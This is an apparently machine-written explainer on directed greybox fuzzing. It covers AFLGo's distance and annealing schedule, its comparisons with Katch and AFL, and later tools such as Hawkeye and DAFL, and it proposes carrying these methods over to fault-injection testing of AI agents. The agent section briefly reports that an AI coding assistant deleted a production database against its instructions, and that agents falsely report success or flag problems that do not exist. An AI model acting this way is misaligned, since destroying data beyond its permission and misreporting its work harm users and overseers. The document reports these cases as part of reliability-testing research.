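# Directed greybox fuzzing toward chosen target conditions, from program locations to agent outcomes

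## Fuzzing, agents and the aim of a directed search

Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see which ones break it. Directed greybox fuzzing steers those inputs toward a place the tester has chosen, such as a recently changed line of code. The word "fuzzing" dates from the 1990s, when Miller and colleagues used a random testing tool to find out how reliable UNIX programs were. *Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Pham and colleagues, 2017) introduced the directed greybox kind, together with a tool called AFLGo. Dozens of variants have followed. More recently, *SeedSmith* (2026) uses a language model to write the starting inputs for directed fuzzers.

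Testers now face a similar problem with agents, in which a language model works on a task by calling tools and reading their results over many steps. Tools fail in ordinary ways, such as when a request times out or a list comes back with an entry missing. A tester may want to know which of these failures would lead an agent to delete something it cannot restore, or to give up on a task it could have finished. It is an open question whether a search can target such an outcome the way a directed fuzzer targets a line of code, and any answer has to start with how fuzzers do it.

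### The greybox loop

Fuzzers differ in how much they examine a program's internals. A blackbox fuzzer only runs the program. A whitebox fuzzer analyses the code and solves logical constraints to compute an input that takes a given path, which is precise but slow. A greybox fuzzer falls between the two. It takes a few quick measurements of each run and uses them to choose the next input.

The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing* illustrates this with a program of a few lines called `crashme`. The program checks whether the first character of its input is "b", then whether the second is "a", the third "d" and the fourth "!". Only if all four match does it fail. Greybox fuzzing of such a program goes round this loop:

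1. Choose a seed, an input that the fuzzer has kept as a starting point. At first there is only one, the word "good".
2. Assign energy to the seed, meaning an amount of effort. The rule for doing so is the power schedule. In AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), the fuzzer on which AFLGo builds, energy sets how many new inputs to make from the seed. In the Fuzzing Book's simpler code it sets the probability of picking the seed at all.
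3. Mutate the seed by deleting, inserting or altering characters at random. "good" might become "cood".
4. Run the program on the new input and record which parts of the code it executed.
5. If the program crashed, save the input in a separate collection.
6. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, keep it as a new seed. Otherwise throw it away, and go back to step 1.

Step 6 lets the greybox fuzzer find the letters of "bad!" one at a time by keeping each partial success. Generating four printable characters at random would produce "bad!" about once in 81 million tries. In one run of 30,000 inputs, a fuzzer without step 6 got no further than "bo". The greybox version ended after 0.36 seconds with the seeds "good", "bo", "baof" and "bad4u", the last of which is one character short of the crash.

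How energy is divided among seeds also matters. In another pair of runs, of 10,000 inputs each, the Fuzzing Book compared a schedule that treats all seeds alike with one that favours seeds on rarely taken paths. The failing line was reached by 62 inputs under the first schedule and 219 under the second. These are single runs of a random process, so the exact figures mean little, but the reason for the difference is clear. Most inputs made from "good" fail at the first letter again, while those made from "bad4u" are much more likely to reach the failing line.

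A fuzzer needs instrumentation to track which code an input reaches. Instrumentation is extra code that the compiler inserts to count events as the program runs. The natural unit to track is the basic block, a sequence of instructions that always execute together because no jump leads into or out of the middle. AFL's instrumentation records each transition from one block to another and roughly how often it occurs. The code that a run or a whole campaign has executed is its coverage, and a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps inputs that add to the campaign's coverage.

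Two graphs describe how the parts of a program connect. The control-flow graph of a function has a node for each basic block and an arrow wherever one block can follow another. For `crashme`, it shows four tests in a row, each leading either to the next step or to the end of the function, with the failure after the last test. The call graph has a node for each function and an arrow wherever one function can call another. Compilers can produce both graphs without running the program. Directing a search therefore takes little effort for programs, because a tool can calculate in advance how many steps separate each block from the tester's target.

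### When the tester already knows where to go

Coverage guidance suits a tester who doesn't know where the bugs are. It credits a newly reached branch in old code as much as one in code written last week. In *SoK*, a survey of 42 fuzzers that appeared between January 2017 and January 2022, Wang, Zhou and colleagues object that most code contains no bug worth finding. They cite a count in which only 3% of the source files in the Firefox browser had vulnerabilities.

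The Heartbleed bug let outsiders read private data from the memory of servers that used the OpenSSL encryption library. It entered the library in a single change on New Year's Eve 2011, and two years passed before anyone found it. Böhme and colleagues point out that the change added just over 500 lines to a library that had almost half a million when they wrote. A fuzzer that spread its effort evenly over the whole library would have devoted about a thousandth of it to the new lines.

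The standard reason for having a target is a recent patch. The tester names the changed lines and asks for inputs that exercise them. A crash report from a user's machine can also supply targets. Such reports usually include the stack trace, a list of the function calls in progress at the crash, but omit the input to protect the user's privacy. The developers can set those calls as targets and search for an input that reproduces the crash. Static analysis supplies a third kind of target. An analyser reads the code without running it and flags a possible bug, such as a buffer overflow. A fuzzer that reaches the flagged line and triggers the overflow confirms the warning. If the fuzzer never reaches the line, the result is much less conclusive, because the line may be unreachable or the search may have been poor.

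The Fuzzing Book tests how much direction helps on a toy program that encodes a maze, with one function per tile, and reads the letters U, D, L and R as moves. An ordinary greybox fuzzer tried 20,000 inputs and kept 1,359 seeds, none of which solved the maze. The book then used the call graph to count how many calls separate each tile from the exit, and gave more energy to seeds whose tiles were closer on average. This first directed fuzzer also found no solution. A second one used the same counts but rescaled each seed's average against the nearest and farthest seeds found so far, and 546 of the seeds it kept solved the maze. Distance (a number that estimates how far a run was from the target, with zero meaning it got there) therefore helped only once the power schedule gave enough weight to the differences between seeds. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of direction because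 the plain fuzzer is a weak baseline. The book expects an undirected schedule that favours rare paths to do much better, since the rarest path in this maze happens to lead to the exit.

A target can be a kind of behaviour as well as a line of code. Wang and colleagues count a fuzzer as directed if it searches for a behaviour such as excessive memory use, even if no one marked a location beforehand. Both kinds of target are target conditions, which are checkable statements about a run that the search tries to make true. Examples are "the run executed line 1480" and "the program used more than two gigabytes of memory".

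### From programs to agents

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary code that carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes agents as calling tools over many turns, changing the state of their environment and adapting as they go. The trajectory is the full record of one run, including every output, tool call and tool result. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end of the run. An agent can end a run by writing that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

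Agents do sometimes produce serious unwanted outcomes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it. Testers look for such outcomes before deployment by injecting faults, which are deliberate disturbances of the agent's environment that imitate ordinary breakdowns. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) specify each fault by the boundary where it acts (for instance, between the agent and a tool), the condition that triggers it (such as a particular call in the sequence), and the operation it performs (delaying the response, raising an error, or replacing the content with something corrupted).

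Agents notice some faults more easily than others. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and injected one of four faults once per run: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a well-formed result with wrong content. When the tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of runs, compared with 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs where nothing was wrong.

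A false report of success is harder still to catch. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must change a flight reservation. The injected fault blocks the change, but the tool still reports success. Depending on the run, the agent may look the reservation up again before telling the customer anything, only afterwards, or never. The fault's effect depends on this later choice, so the kind of fault, its timing and the task around it could all matter, and a search over faults can vary all three.

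The parts of the greybox loop carry over to such a search fairly directly:

| Fuzzing a program | Searching over agent runs |
|---|---|
| Input | Task setup together with its faults |
| Mutation | A change to a fault's kind, timing or content |
| Execution | One attempt at the task, which leaves a trajectory |
| Instrumentation | A log of tool calls and their results |
| New coverage | A sequence of tool calls that no earlier run produced |
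| Crash | An unwanted outcome |
| Target line of code | A target condition on the run |
| Distance in the program graphs | No ready-made counterpart |

The row on coverage comes from *VeriGrey* by Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), a group that includes two of AFLGo's inventors. They built a greybox fuzzer for agents and argue that code coverage is the wrong signal for it. An agent may run the same harness code whether it reads a file or overwrites one, because the neural network determines which it does. VeriGrey therefore records the order of tool calls and keeps inputs that produce a new order. It found clearly fewer failures when the group switched this feedback off. VeriGrey is a security tool that mutates hostile text rather than accidental faults, so it supports the loop as a whole more than any particular way of mutating faults.

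Crashes also need some translation. A program crash is easy to detect, but someone has to write the check, or oracle, that decides whether an agent run ended in the unwanted outcome. The last row of the table is the hardest to translate. A compiler can map every route through a program before the first run, but nobody can extract a comparable map of what a language model might do next. An agent search therefore has no arrows to count and must measure distance another way.

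### Cost and repetition

Even with a good distance, an agent search would face conditions that program fuzzers rarely meet, including the price of each run. AFLGo executes several thousand inputs per second. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) calculated the cost of running different agents once over 48 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues to repair. The most accurate agent cost $170.78 and a cheaper contender $34.16, or about $3.56 and $0.71 per task. These figures cover only the model's tokens and leave out hosting, external tools and human review. At those prices, the 30,000 inputs that the toy fuzzer ran in a third of a second would cost between $21,000 and $107,000.

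Time is also a constraint. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs run faster, allows up to eight hours per run. Kraishan's study comprised 1,920 runs, fewer than AFLGo executes in a second. A search with so few runs cannot rely on luck, and has to get more information from each run than whether it did something new.

The other condition is that agent runs vary even when nobody changes anything. A crashing input will usually crash a program again, so a fuzzer can save the file and move on. But Kraishan found that two fault-free runs of the same agent task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Every recorded field had to match, so some of the mismatches may have been harmless. Only the missing tool clearly lowered the rate of reaching the fault-free end state, to 39.9%. The effects of the other three faults could not be distinguished from the ordinary variation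 between runs. A tester who ran the timeout once per task would have seen many changed end states and could easily have blamed the timeout for them.

Results can vary between runs even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always choose its most likely next word. *WatchPoint* (2026) used this setting for 980 web-development tasks, and 113 of them (11.5%) still changed between pass and fail across runs. The variation also affects the information an agent has when it acts. He et al. repeated runs with the same fault and the same agent, and in 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs, the agent differed in whether or when it encountered the evidence that contradicted the fault.

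A fault changes the probability of an outcome rather than determining it, so each run in the search is only one sample. If a fault leads to a deletion in 5% of runs, a single run will miss it 19 times out of 20, and the tester needs 14 runs for a better than even chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). At the SWE-bench prices, those 14 runs would cost roughly $10 to $50 for that one fault.

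## Steering toward a line of code: AFLGo's distance and schedule

Before AFLGo, most tools for reaching a chosen line were whitebox fuzzers that relied on symbolic execution. They treat the input bytes as unknowns, express the condition at each branch of a path as a logical formula, and use a constraint solver to search for bytes that satisfy all the conditions. *KATCH* (Marinescu and Cadar, 2013) combined this with heuristics for reaching a patch's code quickly, and Böhme and colleagues considered it the state of the art in patch testing.

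Heartbleed shows how Katch works. The faulty copying happens at line 1480 of the patched file, and the program gets there only if a test at line 1465 finds that the incoming message is of the "heartbeat request" type. Katch deals with one changed block at a time:

1. Pick the existing test input that comes closest to the target. Suppose it reaches line 1465 but carries the wrong message type.
2. Collect the conditions of all the branches on that input's path, and find the branch nearest to the target. Here it is the one at line 1465.
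3. Negate that condition and keep the ones before it.
4. Pass the result to the solver. The answer is a message of the right type, which executes line 1480.

A greybox fuzzer can run several orders of magnitude more inputs in the time Katch takes to produce one. Katch can also get stuck because it greedily chooses the nearest branch, and it starts over for every target.

AFLGo estimates how far each seed's run was from the targets and generates a larger number of random mutations from the seeds that came closer. It does not work out which input bytes are needed to take a branch.

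### Counting calls and blocks

AFLGo starts with the call graph. The distance between two functions is the number of arrows on the shortest route from one to the other. Testers often set many targets at once, such as every line in a patch, so AFLGo needs a single number for a function that can reach several of them. If the target functions it can reach are d₁, d₂, … dₖ calls away, its function-level distance is

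D = 1 / (1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + … + 1/dₖ)

A function that cannot reach any target has no distance.

Böhme and colleagues illustrate the formula with two targets. One function is 2 calls from each target, and another is 1 call from one target and 3 from the other. An ordinary average gives both functions a distance of 2. The formula gives 1/(1/2 + 1/2) = 1 for the first and 1/(1/1 + 1/3) = 3/4 for the second, so the second counts as closer. This suits a search in which reaching any one target is already useful.

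The paper calls this a harmonic mean, but a harmonic mean has the count k in the numerator and would give 2 and 3/2. Leaving out the count does not change the ranking of functions that can reach the same number of targets, but it matters when the numbers differ. A function that is 2 calls from a single target gets a distance of 2, while one that is 2 calls from each of two targets gets 1. A true harmonic mean would give both 2.

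AFLGo's released code does include the count. Anquanke's *AFLGo 分析* (2021), a Chinese walk-through of the source code, quotes the lines that compute the distance. The code multiplies by the count and also adds 1 to every path length, which avoids a division by zero when a function itself contains a target. In the two-target example, the code gives 3 for the function in the middle and 8/3 for the other. The ranking is unchanged, but a reimplementation based on the paper will produce different numbers from one based on the code.

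Function distances cannot separate two inputs that enter the same function and take different branches there. AFLGo therefore also gives a distance to each basic block, by one of three rules:

- A target block has distance 0.
- A block that calls a function from which a target is reachable gets 10 times that function's distance. If it calls several such functions, the smallest distance counts.
- Any other block gets its distance by way of the calling blocks in its own function. For each calling block, AFLGo adds the number of steps needed to get there to the calling block's own distance. It then combines these sums with the same reciprocal formula.

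The constant 10 makes one extra call count as much as ten steps between blocks. Suppose a block is 2 steps from a call to a function whose distance is 1, so the block's distance is 2 + 10 = 12. If the block is also 5 steps from a call to a function whose distance is 3, that second route has length 5 + 30 = 35, and the two combine to 1/(1/12 + 1/35), or about 8.9. The second route lowers the block's distance even though it is much longer than the first. Multiplying by the number of routes, as a harmonic mean does, would give about 17.9, so the second route would raise the distance instead.

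### One number for each seed

The distance of a seed is the plain average of the block distances along its run:

d(s) = (sum of the distances of the executed blocks) / (number of executed blocks)

This average is zero only if the run executes nothing but target blocks. A run that reaches the target through five blocks at distances 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 gets a seed distance of 2. A run that falls short can get a lower seed distance than one that reaches the target, because AFLGo's instrumentation counts a block every time it executes. For example, if a run passes blocks at distances 4, 3 and 2 and then loops seven times through a block at distance 1, its average is 1.6. The seed distance can help divide up effort, but it cannot show whether a run met the target condition, which takes a separate check such as a crash or a record that the target line ran.

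Sources also differ on how to treat blocks with no route to a target. Ralli and Coppa (2026), in *BullsEye*, treat them as infinitely far away and object that they inflate the average. In the code that Anquanke quotes, such blocks have no distance and are left out of both the sum and the block count, so a long detour through irrelevant code would leave a seed's distance unchanged.

Raw averages differ widely between programs, so AFLGo rescales them against the nearest and farthest seeds found so far:

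d̃ = (d − smallest d) / (largest d − smallest d)

Three seeds at distances 8, 12 and 20 get rescaled distances of 0, 1/3 and 1. The same rescaling allowed the Fuzzing Book's second directed fuzzer to solve its maze. Böhme and colleagues also tried rescaling each block's distance before averaging, but the seeds' values then bunched together.

The rescaled distance is purely relative. The nearest seed always gets 0, however far it is from the target, and one outlier can change the other seeds' scores. If a new seed has distance 68, the score of the seed at 20 drops from 1 to 0.2, even though its distance hasn't changed.

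### What happens before the first run

AFLGo does the computationally heavy part of this work when it compiles the program. The tester first lists each target's file name and line number in a file. Following the instructions in AFLGo's repository, the tester then compiles the program once to extract the call graph and control-flow graphs. A separate program uses shortest paths to calculate a distance for each block. A second compilation inserts these distances into the program, along with a few instructions in each block that add its distance to a running total and add 1 to a counter.

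At run time, the fuzzer only has to divide the total by the counter and rescale the result. The total and counter fit into 16 bytes of memory that the program shares with the fuzzer. AFLGo therefore keeps most of AFL's speed.

An early version of AFLGo joined all the functions into one graph and measured distances there. Building the graph took several hours, and computing the distances could take several more. The published version searches the call graph and each function's control-flow graph separately. For n functions with m blocks each, this reduces the worst-case work from the order of n²m² to n² + nm². With 1,000 functions of 20 blocks each, the work falls from 400 million steps to 1.4 million. In practice, preparation time fell from hours to minutes.

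The tester has to repeat the preparation for every new set of targets, while an undirected fuzzer can use the same compiled program throughout. The added time depends on the program. *LIBAFLGO* (Geretto, Jemmett and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt AFLGo's method on a modern fuzzer with a faster compilation process. Adding the distances lengthened the build from 17 to about 20 seconds for the image library LibPNG, and from about two and a half to six minutes for the programming language PHP.

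The accuracy of a distance computed in advance depends on the graphs used to compute it. Programs often call a function through a pointer, an address looked up at run time, and AFLGo's call graph omits these indirect calls. In the AFLGo group's patch-testing experiment, more than half of the changed blocks could be reached only through indirect calls or jumps. Böhme (2017), in *AFLGo*, a mailing-list thread that announced the tool, explains that the group first filled the gaps by recording which functions ran during ordinary tests, but dropped the idea because merging those records into the graphs took too long.

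### The annealing schedule

Once each seed has a distance, the power schedule turns it into energy. AFLGo borrows simulated annealing for this, a search method named after the slow cooling of metal. The search has a temperature that falls over time. While the temperature is high, the search often accepts a worse solution, which helps it get out of dead ends. As the temperature falls, it comes to accept only improvements.

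In AFLGo the temperature T controls how strongly distance affects energy. At time t it is

T = 20^(−t/tₓ)

The tester chooses tₓ, the time at which the search should have moved from exploring widely to exploiting its closest seeds. The number 20 comes from the group's decision to treat a temperature of 0.05, or 1/20, as the start of exploitation. A seed with rescaled distance d̃ then gets the value

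p = (1 − d̃)(1 − T) + 0.5T

AFL already has a schedule of its own, which takes into account such things as a seed's size and how fast it runs. AFLGo multiplies the energy from that schedule by

f = 2^(10(p − 0.5))

Ten minutes into a search with tₓ set to 40 minutes, the temperature is 20^(−0.25), or about 0.47. For the closest seed, d̃ is 0, so p is 0.53 + 0.24, or about 0.76, and the factor is about 6.2. For the farthest seed, d̃ is 1, so p is about 0.24 and the factor is about 0.16. Where AFL would make 1,000 new inputs from each seed, AFLGo makes roughly 6,200 from the closest and 160 from the farthest.

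Substituting one formula into the other makes the schedule easier to read:

f = 2^(10(1 − T)(0.5 − d̃))

A seed exactly halfway between the nearest and the farthest always keeps the energy AFL would have given it. Nearer seeds gain and farther ones lose, and the gap widens as T falls. With tₓ at 40 minutes, the factors develop like this:

| Time | Temperature | Factor for closest seed | Factor for farthest seed |
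|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 min | 0.47 | 6.2 | 0.16 |
| 20 min | 0.22 | 14.7 | 0.07 |
| 40 min | 0.05 | 26.9 | 0.04 |
| 80 min | 0.0025 | 31.7 | 0.03 |

The factors approach 32 and 1/32 but never reach them, so AFLGo never entirely stops fuzzing a distant seed. The shift from exploration to exploitation is gradual, and the closest seed already gets almost 15 times its normal energy halfway to tₓ.

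These large factors amplify the effect of the relative scale. Late in a search, the seed at distance 20 in the earlier example would get about 1/32 of its normal energy. Once the outlier at 68 arrived and the seed's rescaled distance fell to 0.2, the seed would get about eight times its normal energy.

Distance affects only how much AFLGo mutates a seed. If a mutated input comes closer to the target but executes no new code, AFLGo throws it away, as AFL would. Ralli and Coppa's fuzzer, BullsEye, also keeps inputs that come closer to satisfying an important comparison.

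### Why the search explores first

The simplest directed search, which would put all its effort into the closest seed from the start, fails when the shortest path in the graph is one that no input can follow. For example, a path might include one test that requires a message to be longer than 100 bytes and a later test that requires the same message to be shorter than 50. The graph has arrows all the way to the target even though no message can pass both tests.

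Böhme and colleagues describe a search that starts with two seeds. One has taken a branch with a short but impossible route to the target, and the other has taken a branch with a longer route that works. AFLGo scores the first seed as closer, but mutations of the second are more likely to reach the target. Because both seeds get about the same energy early on, the search has a chance to advance along the longer route. If it finds a seed there that is closer than both of the originals, the later, greedier phase will concentrate on that seed.

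Konstantin Serebryany, who worked on Google's continuous fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz, wrote in the announcement thread that if the shortest path is impossible, giving less energy to the longer ones makes things worse. Böhme replied that annealing solves this, since AFLGo begins much like AFL and gives distance more weight over time.

The reply holds only if exploration finds a seed closer to the target than the dead-end seed before tₓ. Otherwise, the dead-end seed will get nearly the largest possible share of energy. Annealing delays this mistake but does not correct the distance measure that caused it, so later tools changed that measure.

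A good value for tₓ is hard to choose in advance. Böhme and colleagues used 20 hours of a 24-hour search in one experiment and 7 hours of an 8-hour search in another. The repository's suggested value is 45 minutes for a run of about an hour, while the default in the code is 10 minutes. In the tests behind the Anquanke walk-through, no single setting worked across programs, and finding a good one took many trial runs. Ralli and Coppa also object to having one clock for the whole search. If the fuzzer first reaches an important branch late in the search, the temperature is already low and the fuzzer will explore little beyond that branch. BullsEye starts a separate clock for each such branch.

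### Heartbleed and patches: AFLGo against Katch

Böhme and colleagues first compared AFLGo with Katch on the change that introduced Heartbleed. Both tools started from the same seeds, none of which executed the changed code. AFLGo exposed the bug in all 30 runs, after 19 minutes and 19 seconds on average. Katch was run once and did not expose the bug within 24 hours.

This is good evidence that a greybox fuzzer can beat symbolic execution on such a bug, but it provides little evidence about whether directing the fuzzer helped. AFLGo found Heartbleed after 19 minutes. With tₓ at 20 hours, the temperature at that point is still about 0.95 and the closest seed gets only about 18% more energy than under AFL, so AFLGo was behaving almost like undirected AFL.

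Details of the test setup could easily outweigh the effect of directing the fuzzer. Serebryany reported that plain AFL finds Heartbleed in less than a minute in persistent mode, where one process tests many inputs in a row. In its default mode, AFL starts a new process for each input, which takes over 90% of its time with OpenSSL. Another participant in the thread ran AFL for an hour and 48 minutes without a crash, then got one in a little over five minutes with a different test setup.

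The larger comparison, on patches, used Katch's own benchmark of 356 changes to GNU Binutils and GNU Diffutils, two collections of command-line tools. The changes touched 1,018 basic blocks, 810 of which the existing tests did not cover. Each tool had 10 or 15 minutes per target, depending on the collection. AFLGo ran on one processor core and Katch on four.

AFLGo reached 223 of the 810 blocks, and Katch reached 198. Nearly all of AFLGo's lead came from Binutils, where it reached 159 blocks to Katch's 135. On Diffutils, AFLGo reached 64 and Katch reached 63.

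AFLGo and Katch reached 139 blocks in common. AFLGo reached another 84 that Katch missed, and Katch reached 59 that AFLGo missed. Together they covered 282, or 26% more than AFLGo alone. Böhme and colleagues attribute this to complementary strengths. A solver can satisfy a difficult condition that random mutation would almost never meet, and a fuzzer can try many different paths without getting stuck near one of them.

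Neither tool reached the other 528 blocks. Many contained code for a different operating system or processor, which no input could have executed on the test machines. Others needed a file with a particular internal structure or could be reached only through the indirect calls missing from the graphs. So a low score in a directed search can reflect impossible targets as well as a poor search.

AFLGo also found 13 previously unreported bugs and 4 of the 7 that Katch had found. For 7 of the 13 new bugs, the functions active at the crash included a target, and another 5 bugs were close to one. But Serebryany pointed out that the benchmark did not include plain AFL. Böhme answered that the experiment was meant to compare greybox fuzzing with symbolic execution. Without that baseline, the experiment cannot show how many of the blocks or bugs an undirected fuzzer would have reached.

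### Known crashes: AFLGo against AFL

The group tested the effect of directing the fuzzer by trying to reproduce ten known vulnerabilities in LibPNG and Binutils. They gave AFLGo the functions in each crash's stack trace as targets, then ran AFLGo and AFL 20 times each for up to eight hours, with tₓ set to seven hours. They counted a run that did not reproduce the crash as eight hours, so the averages for the hardest cases are too low. The table lists the vulnerabilities by their numbers in the public CVE catalogue, and a speed-up below 1 means that AFLGo was slower.

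| Vulnerability | AFLGo, mean time | AFL, mean time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibPNG 2011-2501 | 6 min | 18 min | 2.81 |
| LibPNG 2011-3328 | 40 min | 3 h (18 of 20 runs) | 4.48 |
| LibPNG 2015-8540 | 26 s | 4 min 34 s | 10.66 |
| Binutils 2016-4487 | 2 min | 4 min | 1.64 |
| Binutils 2016-4488 | 11 min | 17 min | 1.53 |
| Binutils 2016-4489 | 3 min | 7 min | 2.25 |
| Binutils 2016-4490 | 1 min 33 s | 59 s | 0.64 |
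| Binutils 2016-4491 | 6 h 38 min (5 of 20 runs) | 5 h 46 min (7 of 20 runs) | 0.85 |
| Binutils 2016-4492 | 9 min | 16 min | 1.92 |
| Binutils 2016-6131 | 5 h 53 min (6 of 20 runs) | 7 h 19 min (2 of 20 runs) | 1.24 |

AFLGo was faster in eight of the ten cases. Böhme and colleagues conclude that it is effectively directed, but its schedule makes some of these gains hard to explain. After 26 seconds of a search with tₓ set to seven hours, the closest seed gets about 1% more energy than under AFL, which can hardly account for a tenfold speed-up. The experiment compares two complete programs, so some other difference between them may have contributed. Running AFLGo with the distance switched off would have shown whether the distance caused the gains.

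The case for direction is stronger for LibPNG 2011-3328, because by the 40-minute mark the schedule gives the closest seed about 2.4 times its normal energy and the farthest about 0.4 times.

Of the two slower cases, 2016-4490 was reproduced by both tools within about a minute and a half, and Böhme and colleagues note that outside influences on the machine matter at that scale. The other, 2016-4491, took hours, long enough for the schedule to become almost fully greedy. AFLGo reproduced it in 5 runs and AFL in 7. The only other case that took AFLGo hours was 2016-6131, where AFLGo succeeded in 6 runs and AFL in 2. Neither difference was statistically significant. So the results do not show whether the schedule helped on the vulnerabilities that gave it the most time to act.

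Böhme and colleagues also compared AFLGo with BugRedux, a symbolic-execution tool for reproducing crashes, on seven crashes from BugRedux's benchmark. AFLGo reproduced six and BugRedux two. The one AFLGo missed needed two input files, and AFLGo can generate only one. BugRedux works best when it has the full sequence of function calls that led to the crash. Here it had only the stack trace, which is realistic for crash reports from users but omits functions that have already finished.

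### What direction adds when time is not short

Finally, the group adapted AFLGo to OSS-Fuzz's tooling and pointed it at recent changes in seven open-source projects, where it found 26 bugs. Two of the bugs in the XML library libxml2 show why a recent fix makes a good target. The developers had fixed one earlier bug in the code for one kind of name and another in the HTML parser, but similar bugs remained elsewhere in the library. AFLGo found them when directed at the lines changed by those fixes.

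Serebryany objected that three of the seven projects were not on OSS-Fuzz and that the service had probably already found some of the bugs in others and kept them private. He added that plain AFL can find plenty of bugs too. Böhme agreed and narrowed his claim, saying that AFL and AFLGo should find the same bugs given enough time, but that AFLGo finds them sooner. Serebryany replied that the paper had no comparison over months of computing time, so nobody knew whether direction might make a long search worse.

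AFLGo's speed advantage also depends on the fuzzer it is compared with. AFL is no longer maintained, and newer fuzzers are much faster. Geretto and colleagues added AFLGo's distance and schedule to one of these, LibAFL, and compared the result with LibAFL alone. They tested 40 combinations of a known bug and a test program, running each 16 times for up to 24 hours and counting compilation time. The additions made the search significantly faster in one case and significantly slower in six.

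In three of the six cases, the bug was found so quickly that the slightly longer compilation made the difference. But in two others, one in an audio library and one in OpenSSL, the directed version took several hours longer. Geretto and colleagues believe that AFLGo's heuristics steered the fuzzer in the wrong direction.

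## Choosing a better distance when the shortest path misleads

AFLGo's distance can mislead in two ways. Averaging over a run can rank seeds badly even when the compiler's graph of the program is correct, and the graph itself can include paths that no input takes or omit paths that inputs do take. Later fuzzers change the averaging or correct the graph, and some replace the graph with estimates from actual runs.

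### When averaging punishes the path that works

CVE-2017-15939 is a crash in Binutils, in a function that joins file names. To show how AFLGo handles it, Chen, Xue and colleagues, in *Hawkeye*, reduce the program to three routes, with T as the target function:

- a → b → c → d → T, which can crash
- a → e → T, which reaches T harmlessly
- a → e → f, which misses T

Function a is two calls from T by way of e. Functions b, c and d are three, two and one calls away. The route that can crash therefore has an average distance of (2 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0)/5 = 1.6, and the harmless route to T has an average of (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1. The route that misses T averages (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, because f has no distance and is left out. The route that can crash thus ranks last, even behind the one that misses T. Neither AFL nor AFLGo reproduced this crash in ten 24-hour runs.

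Hawkeye, the fuzzer that Chen and colleagues built, adds a second measure. It lists the target function and every function that can lead to it, which here gives a, b, c, d, e and T. A seed earns credit for each listed function it executes, with more credit for those near the target. Hawkeye divides the total by the number of functions that appear in the list, the run or both. It then rescales this similarity c and the distance d to between 0 and 1 and gives the seed a power of

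p = c̃ × (1 − d̃)

Suppose every function earns equal credit. The crashing run covers five of the six functions, the harmless run covers three, and the run that misses covers two. If the pool also holds a seed that stops well before a, at distance 5, the three runs have powers of 0.85, 0.6 and 0.35, which is the right order. Without that fourth seed, the crashing run would be the farthest in the pool, so its d̃ would be 1 and its power 0, whatever its similarity. The repair depends on the pool containing seeds farther away than the crashing run.

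Hawkeye also shortens the distance from a caller to a function it calls in several places. A function called once counts as 2.25 away, while one called in both branches of an if-else counts as 1.56, because a run is more likely to enter it.

Hawkeye reproduced the Binutils crash in 3 of 10 runs. On four known bugs in MJS, a small JavaScript engine, it was clearly faster than AFLGo on three and about equal on the fourth. For the bug with the largest gain, the average time fell from about 3.5 hours to half an hour, with failed runs counted as four hours. Hawkeye also changes the order of seeds and the choice of mutations, so these results do not isolate the effect of the new distance measure.

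### Other averages on the same map

If the average is at fault, a different average might be enough. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *An Empirical Study on the Distance Metric in Guiding Directed Grey-box Fuzzing* by modifying AFLGo to combine distances with its usual reciprocal formula, an arithmetic mean, or the smallest value alone. They also varied the units, counting only calls between functions, counting blocks exactly, or using AFLGo's approximation of ten steps per call. The benchmark was six known bugs, four in the Binutils tool cxxfilt, one in the Flash converter swftophp and one in the XML tool xmllint. They ran each setting ten times per bug, for 24 hours each time.

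The arithmetic mean was on average 1.51 times as fast as AFLGo's formula, and the smallest value was 1.45 times as fast, but neither result was statistically significant. Finer units helped even less. Compared with counting only calls, AFLGo's approximation was 1.04 times as fast and exact block counts were 1.06 times as fast.

The study was too small to rule out moderate differences. On one bug, even a 2.55-fold speedup with the arithmetic mean was not statistically significant. The schedule also gave distance little influence early on, because Wen and colleagues set exploitation to start at 21 hours. When the easiest bug was found, after about half an hour, the closest seed was getting only about 30% more energy than under AFL. But the swftophp bug took 14 to 18 hours on average, by which time distance had nearly its full weight, and no formula did clearly better there either.

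Wen and colleagues also traced each crashing input back through its ancestors. These inputs seldom descended from the seed closest to the target, and often came from one slightly farther away. Half of all mutations produced an input less than about 5% closer to the target than its parent. They conclude that graph distance poorly reflects how hard it is to satisfy the conditions along a path, so a better fuzzer needs more information than distance provides.

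### Leaving out irrelevant code

One such piece of information is which code is relevant to the target. In another swftophp bug, the program reads a file record by record and passes each record to one of more than 80 parsers, only one of which leads to the crash. *DAFL*, by Kim, Choi and colleagues, compares two seeds for this bug: a malformed file that the program rejects immediately, and a well-formed file that gets further into the reading loop. AFLGo favours the malformed file because it assigns that file a distance of 34.5 and the well-formed one 36.75.

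DAFL follows data flow instead of control flow. Starting at the target line, it finds the statements whose values flow into that line, then the statements that feed those, and so on. A statement d steps away gets the score L − d + 1, where L is the largest d. A seed's score is the sum of the scores of the relevant statements it executed, and higher is better. The malformed file executes only the statement that opens the file and scores 1. The other file also reaches the statement that reads the record's type and scores 2. Because DAFL adds scores instead of averaging them, a detour through irrelevant code cannot lower a seed's score.

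DAFL also ignores new coverage outside the functions that contain relevant statements. For this bug, it keeps 4 of the 389 reachable functions. An input whose only new coverage is in the parser for another record type no longer becomes a seed.

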